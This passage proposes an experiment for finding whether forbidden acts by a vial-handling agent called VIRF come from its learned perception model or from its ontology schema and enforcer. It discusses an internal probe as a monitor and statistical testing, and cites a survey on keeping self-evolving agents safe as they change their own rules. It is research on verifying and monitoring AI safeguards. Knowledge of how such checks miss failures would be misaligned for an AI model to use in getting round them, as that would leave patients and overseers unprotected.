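The two sides disagree about where prohibitions usually fail, but an experiment could measure where they do. Researchers could take an agent like VIRF, with its own perception instead of hand-checked records, and collect raw inputs with known answers, such as photographs of vials whose contents they know. They would then run the agent on these inputs with every combination of several successive versions of the ontology and the perception model.

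Whenever a forbidden act went ahead, researchers would correct the ABox by hand and run the case again. If the reasoner then stopped the act, the fault was in the learned model that assigns concept names to objects. If the act still went ahead, the fault was in the schema or in the program that enforces it. If correcting the ABox eliminates most failures, hospitals and robot makers ought to spend most of their effort on testing the learned models. If most failures remain, they ought to focus on comparing schemas, even for agents that rely heavily on neural networks.

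The same experiment could test whether looking inside the network helps. Researchers would add a sedative probe with a fixed threshold to the perception model and count how often it raised an alarm when the model misidentified a vial. The probe would not help if it made the same mistakes as the model.

Tests of a network need many cases because they cover only the inputs that somebody tried, whereas an entailment check covers every set of records that the schema allows. To be 95% confident that a classifier mislabels fewer than one vial in 1,000, a hospital has to test about 3,000 vials like those it will use and find no errors. It also has to repeat the tests after each update.

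The experiment should run through many updates, since an agent that is safe after one update may be unsafe after ten. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers, mostly on agents that change their own memories, tools or rules. They argue that safety has to survive every such change, but found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts adapting again.
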